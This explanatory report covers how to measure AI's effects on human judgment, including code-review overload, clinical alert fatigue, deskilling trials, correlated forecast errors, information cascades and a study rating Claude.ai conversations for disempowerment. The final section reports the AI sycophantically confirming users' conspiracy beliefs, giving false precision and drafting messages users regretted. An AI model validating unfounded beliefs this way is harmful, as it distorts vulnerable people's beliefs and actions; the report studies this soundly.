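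When mistakes could do serious harm, people have to check the AI's work, which takes up some of the time it saves. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure. They took an average of 9.45 minutes with the record and an AI summary, and 10.30 minutes with the record alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A pilot trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned physicians to edit AI drafts or write documents from scratch. Those who edited drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner, which could also be due to chance, but took longer on referrals. Only 17 physicians completed the trial, so it could have been too small to detect a useful time saving.

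These experiments measured understanding, time or paperwork, so they don't show whether people with summaries make better decisions. This gap in the research existed before AI. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* points out that research on overload rarely checks whether people decided well, since few decisions can be judged against an objective standard.

### More code to review

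AI also makes text and code easy to produce, which leaves more for people to read. The best field evidence comes from software companies, where developers submit each change as a "pull request" for others to review. Reviewers either merge the change into the shared code or reject it, and someone can revert (undo) a merged change that causes trouble.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

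| | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Human reviewers commented on 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310, so the number without a human comment quadrupled, from 61 to about 245.

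He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that reviewers caught as many errors as before. The merge rate depends on the same reviewers whose scrutiny had decreased, and a faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and undoes the change rather than patching it.

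The editor's figures illustrate how a revert rate might stay flat while more errors get through. At first, 2 per cent of her documents go out with an error. If someone later finds half of these and withdraws them, the withdrawal rate is 1 per cent. When she is overloaded, 6 per cent go out with an error, but if everyone else is just as busy and finds only one in six, the withdrawal rate is still 1 per cent. The company's data don't prove that this happened there. AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, and the company may have sensibly excused its reviewers from checking the safest changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

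Code reviews in open-source projects are similarly hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of it in the first half of their time in the study and 36.8 per cent in the second, and the number of comments fell by 22 per cent between their first and last reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had started approving AI code out of habit. But better AI code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of its quality.

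Averages can also mislead when a few people submit most of the AI code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that across 224 organisations, the share of pull requests that got a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI code than for other code. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Researchers who use comments to measure effort also need to exclude those written by software. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that these comments can make human scrutiny look greater than it is.

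Reviewers report a burden. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7 per cent called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers at least a minor issue, and 25.9 per cent called them a major problem. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described fatigue and shallow or missed reviews. But reviewers often missed bugs before AI agents arrived. In a study of the Mozilla project cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), 54 per cent of reviews failed to find bugs in changes that were then approved.

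There is good evidence that AI has given some reviewers more to read and that they comment on a smaller share of it, but little direct evidence that they miss more errors as a result. Employers who receive many AI-written job applications probably face the same pressure, but they can't count all their mistakes because they don't see how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

### Alerts in hospitals

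Hospital staff have long received more computer warnings than they can attend to. Many prescribing systems warn of allergies and dangerous drug combinations, usually by applying fixed rules rather than modern AI. Clinicians override 49 to 96 per cent of such alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The rate may be rising. Clinicians at two American medical centres overrode 83.3 per cent of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

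A high override rate is not necessarily a problem, because many alerts should be overridden. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92 per cent were clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. A doctor who accepted only those four would have an override rate of 92 per cent, and so would one who overrode all four and accepted four others. Researchers therefore have to judge whether each override was appropriate, which is one of the aims of the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

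The hospital later cut alerts by 75 per cent, to about 12 per admission. If it kept the four important ones, one alert in three would now matter instead of one in twelve, and doctors would have much better reason to read them.

"Alert fatigue" can refer to overload, where a clinician has too many alerts and too little time, or to desensitisation, where she stops responding to a type of alert because she has seen it so often. An overloaded clinician would override more alerts of every kind on busy days, while a desensitised one would override familiar alerts even on quiet days. Hiring more staff might therefore reduce a hospital's overload problem without reducing desensitisation.

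### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | How many known errors a person catches, and how many correct items she wrongly flags | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| Response time | How long she spends on each item | A quick answer may be easy or careless |
| Secondary task | How much attention the main task leaves over | The second task adds to the load |
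| Workload questionnaire | How demanding she found the work | She may not know what she missed |

Error detection is the closest measure of decision quality, provided that researchers also count false alarms. For example, an editor might catch 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flag 10 per cent of correct documents when she reviews 20 documents, but catch only 40 per cent of errors when she reviews 60. If she still wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct documents, she has become worse at telling good documents from bad. If her false alarms drop to about 1 per cent, she may only have become more reluctant to flag documents.

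A standard way to separate the two is d′ ("d-prime"), which converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. When the editor has 20 documents, her d′ is about 2.1. If her false alarms stay at 10 per cent with 60 documents, d′ falls to about 1.0, and she needs more time or fewer documents. If they drop to 1 per cent, d′ stays at about 2.1, and telling her to flag more documents would help.

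The test must also fit the task. Pilot studies for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) suggested that people who can consult a long text while answering questions may search it for answers instead of trying to understand it. An open-book test could therefore understate how useful a summary would be to someone who had to remember the contents in a meeting.

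Response time is useful only alongside accuracy, and only if it measures the time a person spends working on the item. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from the submission of AI code to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time was probably spent waiting.

In a secondary-task test, the person might press a key whenever she hears a tone while she reads. If she responds more slowly with 60 documents than with 20, the reading is probably taking up more of her attention. The test can reveal strain before she starts to miss errors. It works less well in real offices, where people don't want an extra task.

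Questionnaires are easy to run and can cover a whole working day. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) shows how to combine them with other measures. Its experiment varied how many pieces of information a decision required and recorded accuracy, completion time and perceived workload. These measures can give conflicting results for two common reasons. People may keep up their accuracy by working harder, so they report strain that doesn't yet show in their results. Or they may cope by ignoring some of the information, so they can feel fine while their decisions get worse.

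Hartmann and Weißenberger's review contains examples of the second pattern. In a 1990 experiment by Chewning and Harrell, some participants used fewer pieces of information when they had eight than when they had six, without realising it. In another experiment, people with more information believed they were using more of it, although the share they used had fallen. Most studies in the review found no significant link between the amount of information and people's confidence, so asking the editor how sure she is would be a poor way to find out whether she is overloaded.

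Two self-reports can conflict. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), people felt steadily more overloaded as the number of options rose, but they were more satisfied with their choice from 12 options than from 4 or 24. Neither rating shows who chose better. Whether people like an AI tool is also a poor guide to how much it helps them. The readers in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) generally preferred the versions in which AI did more of the note-taking, but their comprehension scores showed no matching benefit.

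## How to measure effects that build up over time or across many users

An hour-long experiment can show that an editor misses more errors when she has 60 documents to check instead of 20, but not whether she could still find errors by herself after two years of working on drafts that AI had already checked. It also can't show whether every other editor who uses the same AI system misses the same errors, because her error rate would be the same either way.

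### The withdrawal test

To find out whether people have lost a skill through using AI, researchers can run a *withdrawal test*. They measure people's unaided performance before and after a period of AI use, and do the same for a comparison group that works without AI. In an invented example, editors catch 80 of 100 planted errors before they start using AI and 74 a year later. Editors who work without AI go from 80 to 78, perhaps because the second test was harder. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, AI use accounts for a loss of 4 (6 minus 2).

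The comparison group matters even more for learners, who may never acquire the skill. If trainees with AI improve from 50 to 60 and trainees without it improve from 50 to 70, neither group has got worse, but AI has reduced the first group's gain by 10 points.

The timing of the test also matters, because someone who does badly on her first morning without AI may only need to get used to working alone again. If she is as good as ever a week later, using AI had changed her habits without reducing her skill.

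Employers can sometimes expose long-term skill loss by accident when they withdraw a tool that workers have used for years. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who lost an automated system (not AI) after using it for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No experiment on AI has run for nearly that long.

### Doctors who look for polyps

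During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Her detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on how doctors perform without AI after exposure to it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish clinics.

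In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before installation, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies done with the tool off. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

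However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a drop, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

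The results from days when the tool was on give another reason to doubt that lost skill explains the drop. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of those colonoscopies, also lower than before the clinics had the tool, though this difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate on all days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in them had become worse when working without AI, and their data fit either explanation.

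In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. He thought they might have changed their habits instead.

A Norwegian trial removed the tool altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period of AI use. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the rates in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

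| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After the tool's removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after losing the tool than before getting it. But this trial had no comparison group either, and the inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial can't rule out a drop almost as large as the one in Poland.

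Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish design suits a hospital that wants to know what happens when its tool breaks down for a day, and the Norwegian design suits one that is thinking of giving up the tool.

### Learning with AI

Experiments on learning are easier to control. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues on about 1,000 high-school pupils, some of whom had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those pupils did 48 per cent better than the others in practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI. Pupils whose version gave hints instead of solutions had a smaller deficit in the exam.

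Anthropic ran a smaller trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The engineers with AI did worse on a quiz about what they had learnt, especially on questions about finding errors in code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the AI group was also not significantly faster.

In Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people practised fractions for about ten minutes, with or without GPT-5, and then tried three more problems alone. The AI group did much worse in the first experiment, but the two groups were no longer comparable. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and anyone with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. This rule removed 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it. A second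 experiment used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI did better than those who couldn't on a test immediately afterwards, and kept about half of that lead a week later.

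| Task | Unaided score after learning with AI | Unaided score after learning without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 67% |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Unfamiliar topic, same day | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Unfamiliar topic, a week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |

How people used the AI may explain much of the difference. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent said they had used it mainly to get answers. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9 per cent of their AI users as having the AI do their work, and those students' advantage in essay quality had disappeared a week later.

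But people choose how to use AI, so these comparisons can mislead. In the second fractions experiment, people who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the group that had no AI. Both had practised alone, so the AI can't have caused the 12-point gap. People who were better at fractions presumably needed less help, even though the groups' scores on the short, easy pretest didn't differ significantly. The people who asked for answers were probably weaker to begin with, which would explain some of their low scores.

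A researcher can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help, as Bastani and colleagues did with hints and solutions, or by randomly varying how attractive the AI is to use. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, randomly varied the cost of using AI. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not, but that comparison again mixes the AI's effect with differences between the people. Comparing everyone who faced a high cost with everyone who faced a low one would avoid this, because the cost was assigned at random.

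Data from real use cover longer periods but give weaker evidence about causes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to elite competitions. Loss of interest could explain both the slower improvement and the AI use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), published early that year, states that early evidence suggests reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. The evidence is still early, and the Norwegian trial and Contractor and Reyes's experiment have since made it more mixed. Tests on fractions or polyps also provide little evidence about critical thinking in general.

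### Feedback on one's own use of AI

If the harm comes from asking for answers, making people notice when they ask might help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 people in the UK, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test alone. During practice, most had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only if they asked.

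Some participants received *metacognitive feedback*, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding next time. It included no advice on how much help to ask for. A second group earned fewer points for a right answer the more help they had asked for, a third got both the feedback and this reward scheme, and a fourth got neither.

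| Condition | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward scheme | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Averaged over the conditions, people with feedback asked for about 5 points fewer answers than people without it, and scored about 5 or 6 points higher on the test. Both effects were statistically significant in the analysis Maier and colleagues had planned, but that analysis was one-sided, so it could detect only changes in the expected direction. The two-sided confidence interval for the test score's odds ratio (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33) includes 1, the value for no effect. The reward scheme had no clear effect on either measure, although people in it used the assistant less.

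Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. After asking for one answer, people who got no feedback asked for the next one too in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for people who got feedback. Feedback didn't make people noticeably better at predicting their own scores.

AI alone did not significantly lower test scores in this experiment, so there may have been no loss for the feedback to prevent. People who received the feedback did about as well as people who had never had AI. Maier and colleagues think having to ask for a full answer was enough to discourage many people. The experiment also lasted only one session. People may read a message carefully ten times in an afternoon but, after a month, ignore it as easily as a hospital alert.

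### When a lost skill matters

As with the sailor who relied on GPS, a lost skill matters if the tool can fail or if people need the skill to check it. The costs can be very different in the two cases, as an invented example shows. A doctor finds 80 of every 100 growths by herself and 90 with an AI tool. After some years with the tool, she would find only 70 without it. If the tool is down on 2 per cent of days, she finds an average of 89.6, which is still far better than 80. The tool would have to be down half the time before she was worse off than if she had never used it. (An outage on the one day that matters most, for example during a cyberattack on the hospital, could change that.)

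Suppose that the tool alone finds 75 of the 100 growths, and that she reached 90 by finding 15 of the 25 it missed. If she gets worse at looking for herself and finds only 5 of those 25, her total falls to 80 even when the tool works normally. The loss now occurs every day, and she no longer gains anything from the tool.

A withdrawal test can't measure this second loss, because it takes the tool away. Researchers also have to test people with the tool on, using cases it is known to miss, and repeat the test after months of use. Following trainees would be especially useful, since someone who has never learned to find growths by herself can't find the ones the tool misses.

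### A hundred judges worth three

Averaging many people's judgments works well because their errors partly cancel out. If *n* people estimate a number, and their errors are independent with variance σ², the average has an error variance of only σ²/n. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is instead

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

so the group is worth as many independent judges as

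n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between people's errors is r = 0.3, 100 people are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges (100/(1 + 99 × 0.3)). Adding more people, even a million, hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3.

An AI system can make people's errors correlate while making each person more accurate. Suppose 100 people forecast next year's inflation with independent errors of variance σ², and all of them consult one AI whose error has the same variance and is independent of theirs. Each person gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.4 and her own a weight of 0.6. The variance of her error falls from σ² to 0.6²σ² + 0.4²σ², or 0.52σ². But everyone's forecast now includes the AI's error, so their errors have a correlation of 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. The error of the average of all 100 forecasts has a variance of 0.16σ² + 0.36σ²/100,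 or about 0.164σ², compared with 0.01σ² without the AI.

The average of the forecasts is therefore about 16 times worse by this measure, even though each of the 100 people has improved. In an experiment that scored them one at a time, the AI would look like a clear success. That result would be correct for someone who only needs a forecast for her own mortgage, but it would mislead a central bank that averages all the forecasts.

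### When people see one another's judgments

Online, people often see what others think before they make up their own minds. Someone who reads 500 comments calling a story true may count them as 500 separate pieces of evidence. This is a larger version of the double counting that can happen between one person and an AI. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when a platform adds an AI label to the story. In the model, users judge the story one after another. Each user has a private impression of whether it is true and sees the label and all earlier judgments, but not the impressions behind those judgments.

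Suppose that users' impressions are right 70 per cent of the time and the label is right 75 per cent of the time (invented figures). The label marks a story as true, but the first user's impression is that it is false. The label favours "true" by 3 to 1 and her impression favours "false" by 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 9 to 7 that the story is true, and she calls it true. She would have called it true whatever her impression was, so the next user learns nothing from her judgment and is in the same position. This is an *information cascade*, in which people follow what is already public and their own evidence never reaches anyone else. Even if a thousand users agree, their agreement adds no evidence to the label, and they are still right only 75 per cent of the time.

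When a label is right only 65 per cent of the time, the first user goes by her own impression. If she agrees with the label, everyone after her follows it. If she and the next user both contradict it, everyone after them rejects it. If she contradicts it and the next user supports it, their judgments cancel out and the process starts again. When the label is wrong, the first two users both contradict it with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the process restarts with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The crowd therefore eventually overturns a wrong label with probability 0.49/(1 − 0.21), or 62 per cent. By the same reasoning, it keeps a right label 89 per cent of the time. Overall, the crowd is right on 79 per cent of stories.

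So the better label leaves the crowd less accurate, at 75 per cent instead of 79. Lu and colleagues use the term *Gateway* for the point at which the label becomes as accurate as a user's own impression. Above that point, a more accurate label makes the crowd right more often, but nobody corrects the label's mistakes. If 100 users gave their impressions before seeing the label or one another's judgments, and their errors were independent, the majority would almost always be right.

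Real people are less consistent than the users in this model. Lu and colleagues fitted a version of it to data from an earlier experiment on news stories. They found that the average person gave the AI less weight than her own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people. Most people gave the AI too little weight for it to start a cascade by itself, while a minority followed it at once. People who rely too little on AI may get more stories wrong themselves while supplying the independent judgments that let others correct the AI. In simulations, showing different users labels from different AI systems helped keep the crowd's judgments informative.

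### Measuring a whole information environment

A survey could track whether a population's beliefs are getting more accurate. Researchers would regularly ask a random sample of people how likely certain checkable claims are to be true, such as that violent crime rose last year, and calculate Brier scores from their answers. The questions should include some that popular AI systems get wrong, or the survey would record only the benefits of AI. Elections, school reform and many other things could also change the scores, so the trend alone couldn't show AI's effect.

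Researchers can use the same answers to measure how strongly people's errors correlate. People make many of the same mistakes without AI, because they read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. Researchers therefore need to record which AI system each person uses, if any, and check whether two users of the same system share more errors than two users of different systems. Even if they do, the reason may be that people who were already alike chose the same system.

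A fall in the diversity of people's sources could be an early warning, since it can happen before any shared mistake appears. One measure of diversity is the effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. Ten newspapers with 10 per cent of readers each count as 10 sources. If 70 per cent of readers switch to one chatbot and the rest stay evenly spread over the newspapers, the number falls to 2. The measure would overstate diversity if all ten newspapers drafted their articles with the same AI model, so researchers have to trace where the content comes from as well as where people read it. Using the same AI doesn't necessarily make people's work more alike, though. The essays in Contractor and Reyes's experiment were no more similar when students could use AI than when they couldn't.

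Speed of correction is how quickly false beliefs fade after good evidence against them appears. A researcher could survey people repeatedly after a newspaper retracts a story and record how long it takes for half of those who believed it to change their minds. A shared AI system could shorten this time, because a developer who fixes a wrong answer fixes it for every user who asks again. The system could also lengthen the time if nobody notices the mistake because everyone who might have objected had asked the same system. Measuring only from the retraction would miss that delay, so researchers should start timing when the false claim first appears.

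## How to detect impaired judgment in real conversations

Surveys and experiments reach only people who agree to take part, but AI developers hold records of millions of conversations in which people were making real decisions, such as whether to leave a partner or stop a treatment. A transcript rarely includes what the person did next, so researchers have to infer from the text how likely the conversation was to impair the person's judgment.

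Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by its effects on a person's beliefs, value judgments and actions. They looked for it in 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from one week of consumer use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2025.

### From transcripts to ratings

To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading, in four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that had little to do with anyone's judgment, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7 per cent.
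2. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened.
3. Opus wrote short descriptions of the behaviour behind the ratings.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone verbatim.

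Three of the scales measure the potential for distortion:

| Potential for distorting | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI endorses questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
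| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Opus has instructions to rate confident agreement as worse than hedged agreement, and to be stricter when more is at stake. In one example of a severe case, a user wants to invest his life savings according to the phases of the moon, and the AI calls his method impressive. Role-play doesn't count as distorting beliefs if the user knows it is role-play.

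The other four scales measure *amplifying factors*, which may make distortion more likely but are not harmful in themselves, since someone in a crisis, for example, may still get excellent advice. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior whose judgment outranks one's own. Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the AI, dependency means needing it to get through the day, and vulnerability covers circumstances such as a mental health crisis or a major upheaval.

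### What the ratings show

These approximate rates come mostly from a chart in Anthropic's own summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs (potential) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments (potential) | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions (potential) | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
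| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe distortion most often affected beliefs, and did so in 0.076 per cent of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day, a size that Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, would have about 76,000 of these daily.

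Risk varies by topic, so the average is a poor guide for someone who mostly asks about her marriage. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (closer to 9.5 per cent in Anthropic's chart), about 5 per cent of those on health and wellness, and below 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

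Where beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. In some severe cases, users who suspected a plot against them offered coincidences as evidence, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The next most common mechanism was false precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. The beliefs at risk were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. Where actions were at risk, Claude typically wrote complete messages for users to send, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait before replying. Users usually asked for this help and rarely objected to what they got.

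Distortion potential mostly rose with each amplifying factor. This could mean that vulnerable or attached users are at greater risk, but the same model, Opus, rated both distortion potential and amplifying factors from the same text. If emotional language raises Opus's ratings on every scale, the rating method explains some of the link.

Users also seemed to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues assessed more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. This held across subjects, so the reason can't just be that people enjoy talking about relationships more than fixing code. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

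The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, even within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started giving feedback.

### Regret as evidence of harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of *actualised* distortion, because high potential for distortion doesn't mean that harm occurred. For beliefs, the signs included adopting a false belief and acting on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. For actions, the main sign was regret, as when a user sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

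The study found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720) and of actions in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). It found no actualised distortion of value judgments, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because there was no genuine example on which to test the classifier.

Regret reflects the user's own values, but it can also reflect bad luck. For example, a patient might regret taking a drug that was a good choice but didn't work. Regret also often goes unrecorded, because the user has to realise that something went wrong, return to the same conversation and tell the AI.

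People with distorted beliefs are especially unlikely to complain. Most users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and such conversations received above-average approval. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore learn about messages that users regretted but miss most of the false beliefs.

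Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actualised distortion are probably a lower bound, because many cases leave no trace in the conversation. That is right if the classifier rarely flags harm where there is none, but they tested this on only a handful of positive examples.

### How good are the ratings?

To check the main ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would achieve it whenever the person chose none, mild or moderate. An error of one level can also matter, because conversations rated severe count towards the 0.076 per cent and those rated moderate don't. Since only one person rated the conversations, the test can't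 show how closely two people would have agreed.

Some mistakes are visible in the summaries. The second most common form of "authority projection" was users making Claude call *them* "Master" or something similar, the opposite of what the scale should detect. One group of conversations rated as showing moderate vulnerability consisted of long role-plays about suicidal or abused characters, and it was often unclear whether the distress was the user's own.

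The screening model also made mistakes. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, it removed about 12 per cent of those that Opus would have rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it removed the same share in the main sample, the published rates are about 12 per cent too low.

A harder problem is that Opus often can't determine what is true. If a woman describes her husband as manipulative and Claude agrees, Opus may rate this as distorting her beliefs. But the husband may really be manipulative, and Opus has only her account of him. Opus may also miss mistakes that it shares with the Claude models whose conversations it rates.

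The rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected, because each conversation is rated separately. If a woman asks every evening whether her friends secretly dislike her, her conversations might receive 30 mild ratings in a month and no severe ones, even if the conversations together do her serious harm. Another user's conversations might receive ten severe ratings in a week.

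Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there, and a company has reasons to prefer low rates. The rising trend and the approval ratings are not flattering, though, and the team published its rating instructions so that others can use them. Sharma and colleagues presented the study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but outsiders still can't check the ratings against the original conversations.

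### When almost every conversation is harmless

False alarms can distort counts of manipulative replies, and they matter even more when counting conversations that could severely distort beliefs, because these are so rare. Suppose that 760 of every million conversations, or 0.076 per cent, have this severe potential. A hypothetical classifier detects 90 per cent of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 99.9 per cent of the others (its *specificity*). It detects 684 of the 760 and wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,240, so only 41 per cent of its 1,683 flags are right. Anyone who counted every flag as a severe case would report a rate of 0.17 per cent, more than twice the true rate.

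The actual study differs from this example because 0.076 per cent is the share that Opus flagged, and nobody knows the true share. With 760 flags per million, there can't have been more than 760 wrong ones, so the specificity of the whole procedure was at least 99.92 per cent. Tiny differences above that minimum still matter a great deal. This table assumes a sensitivity of 90 per cent:

| Specificity | Right flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Share of flags that are right | True rate |
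|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 60 | 700 | 8% | 0.007% |
| 99.95% | 260 | 500 | 34% | 0.029% |
| 99.99% | 660 | 100 | 87% | 0.073% |
| 100% | 760 | 0 | 100% | 0.084% |

Screening reduces wrong flags because Opus reads only the conversations that screening selects, about 73,500 of every million. But if Opus wrongly rated 1 per cent of those as severe, it would produce 735 wrong flags, almost as many as the total number flagged as severe. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. Doing so would take about 300 harmless conversations with no wrong flags, and ruling out 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

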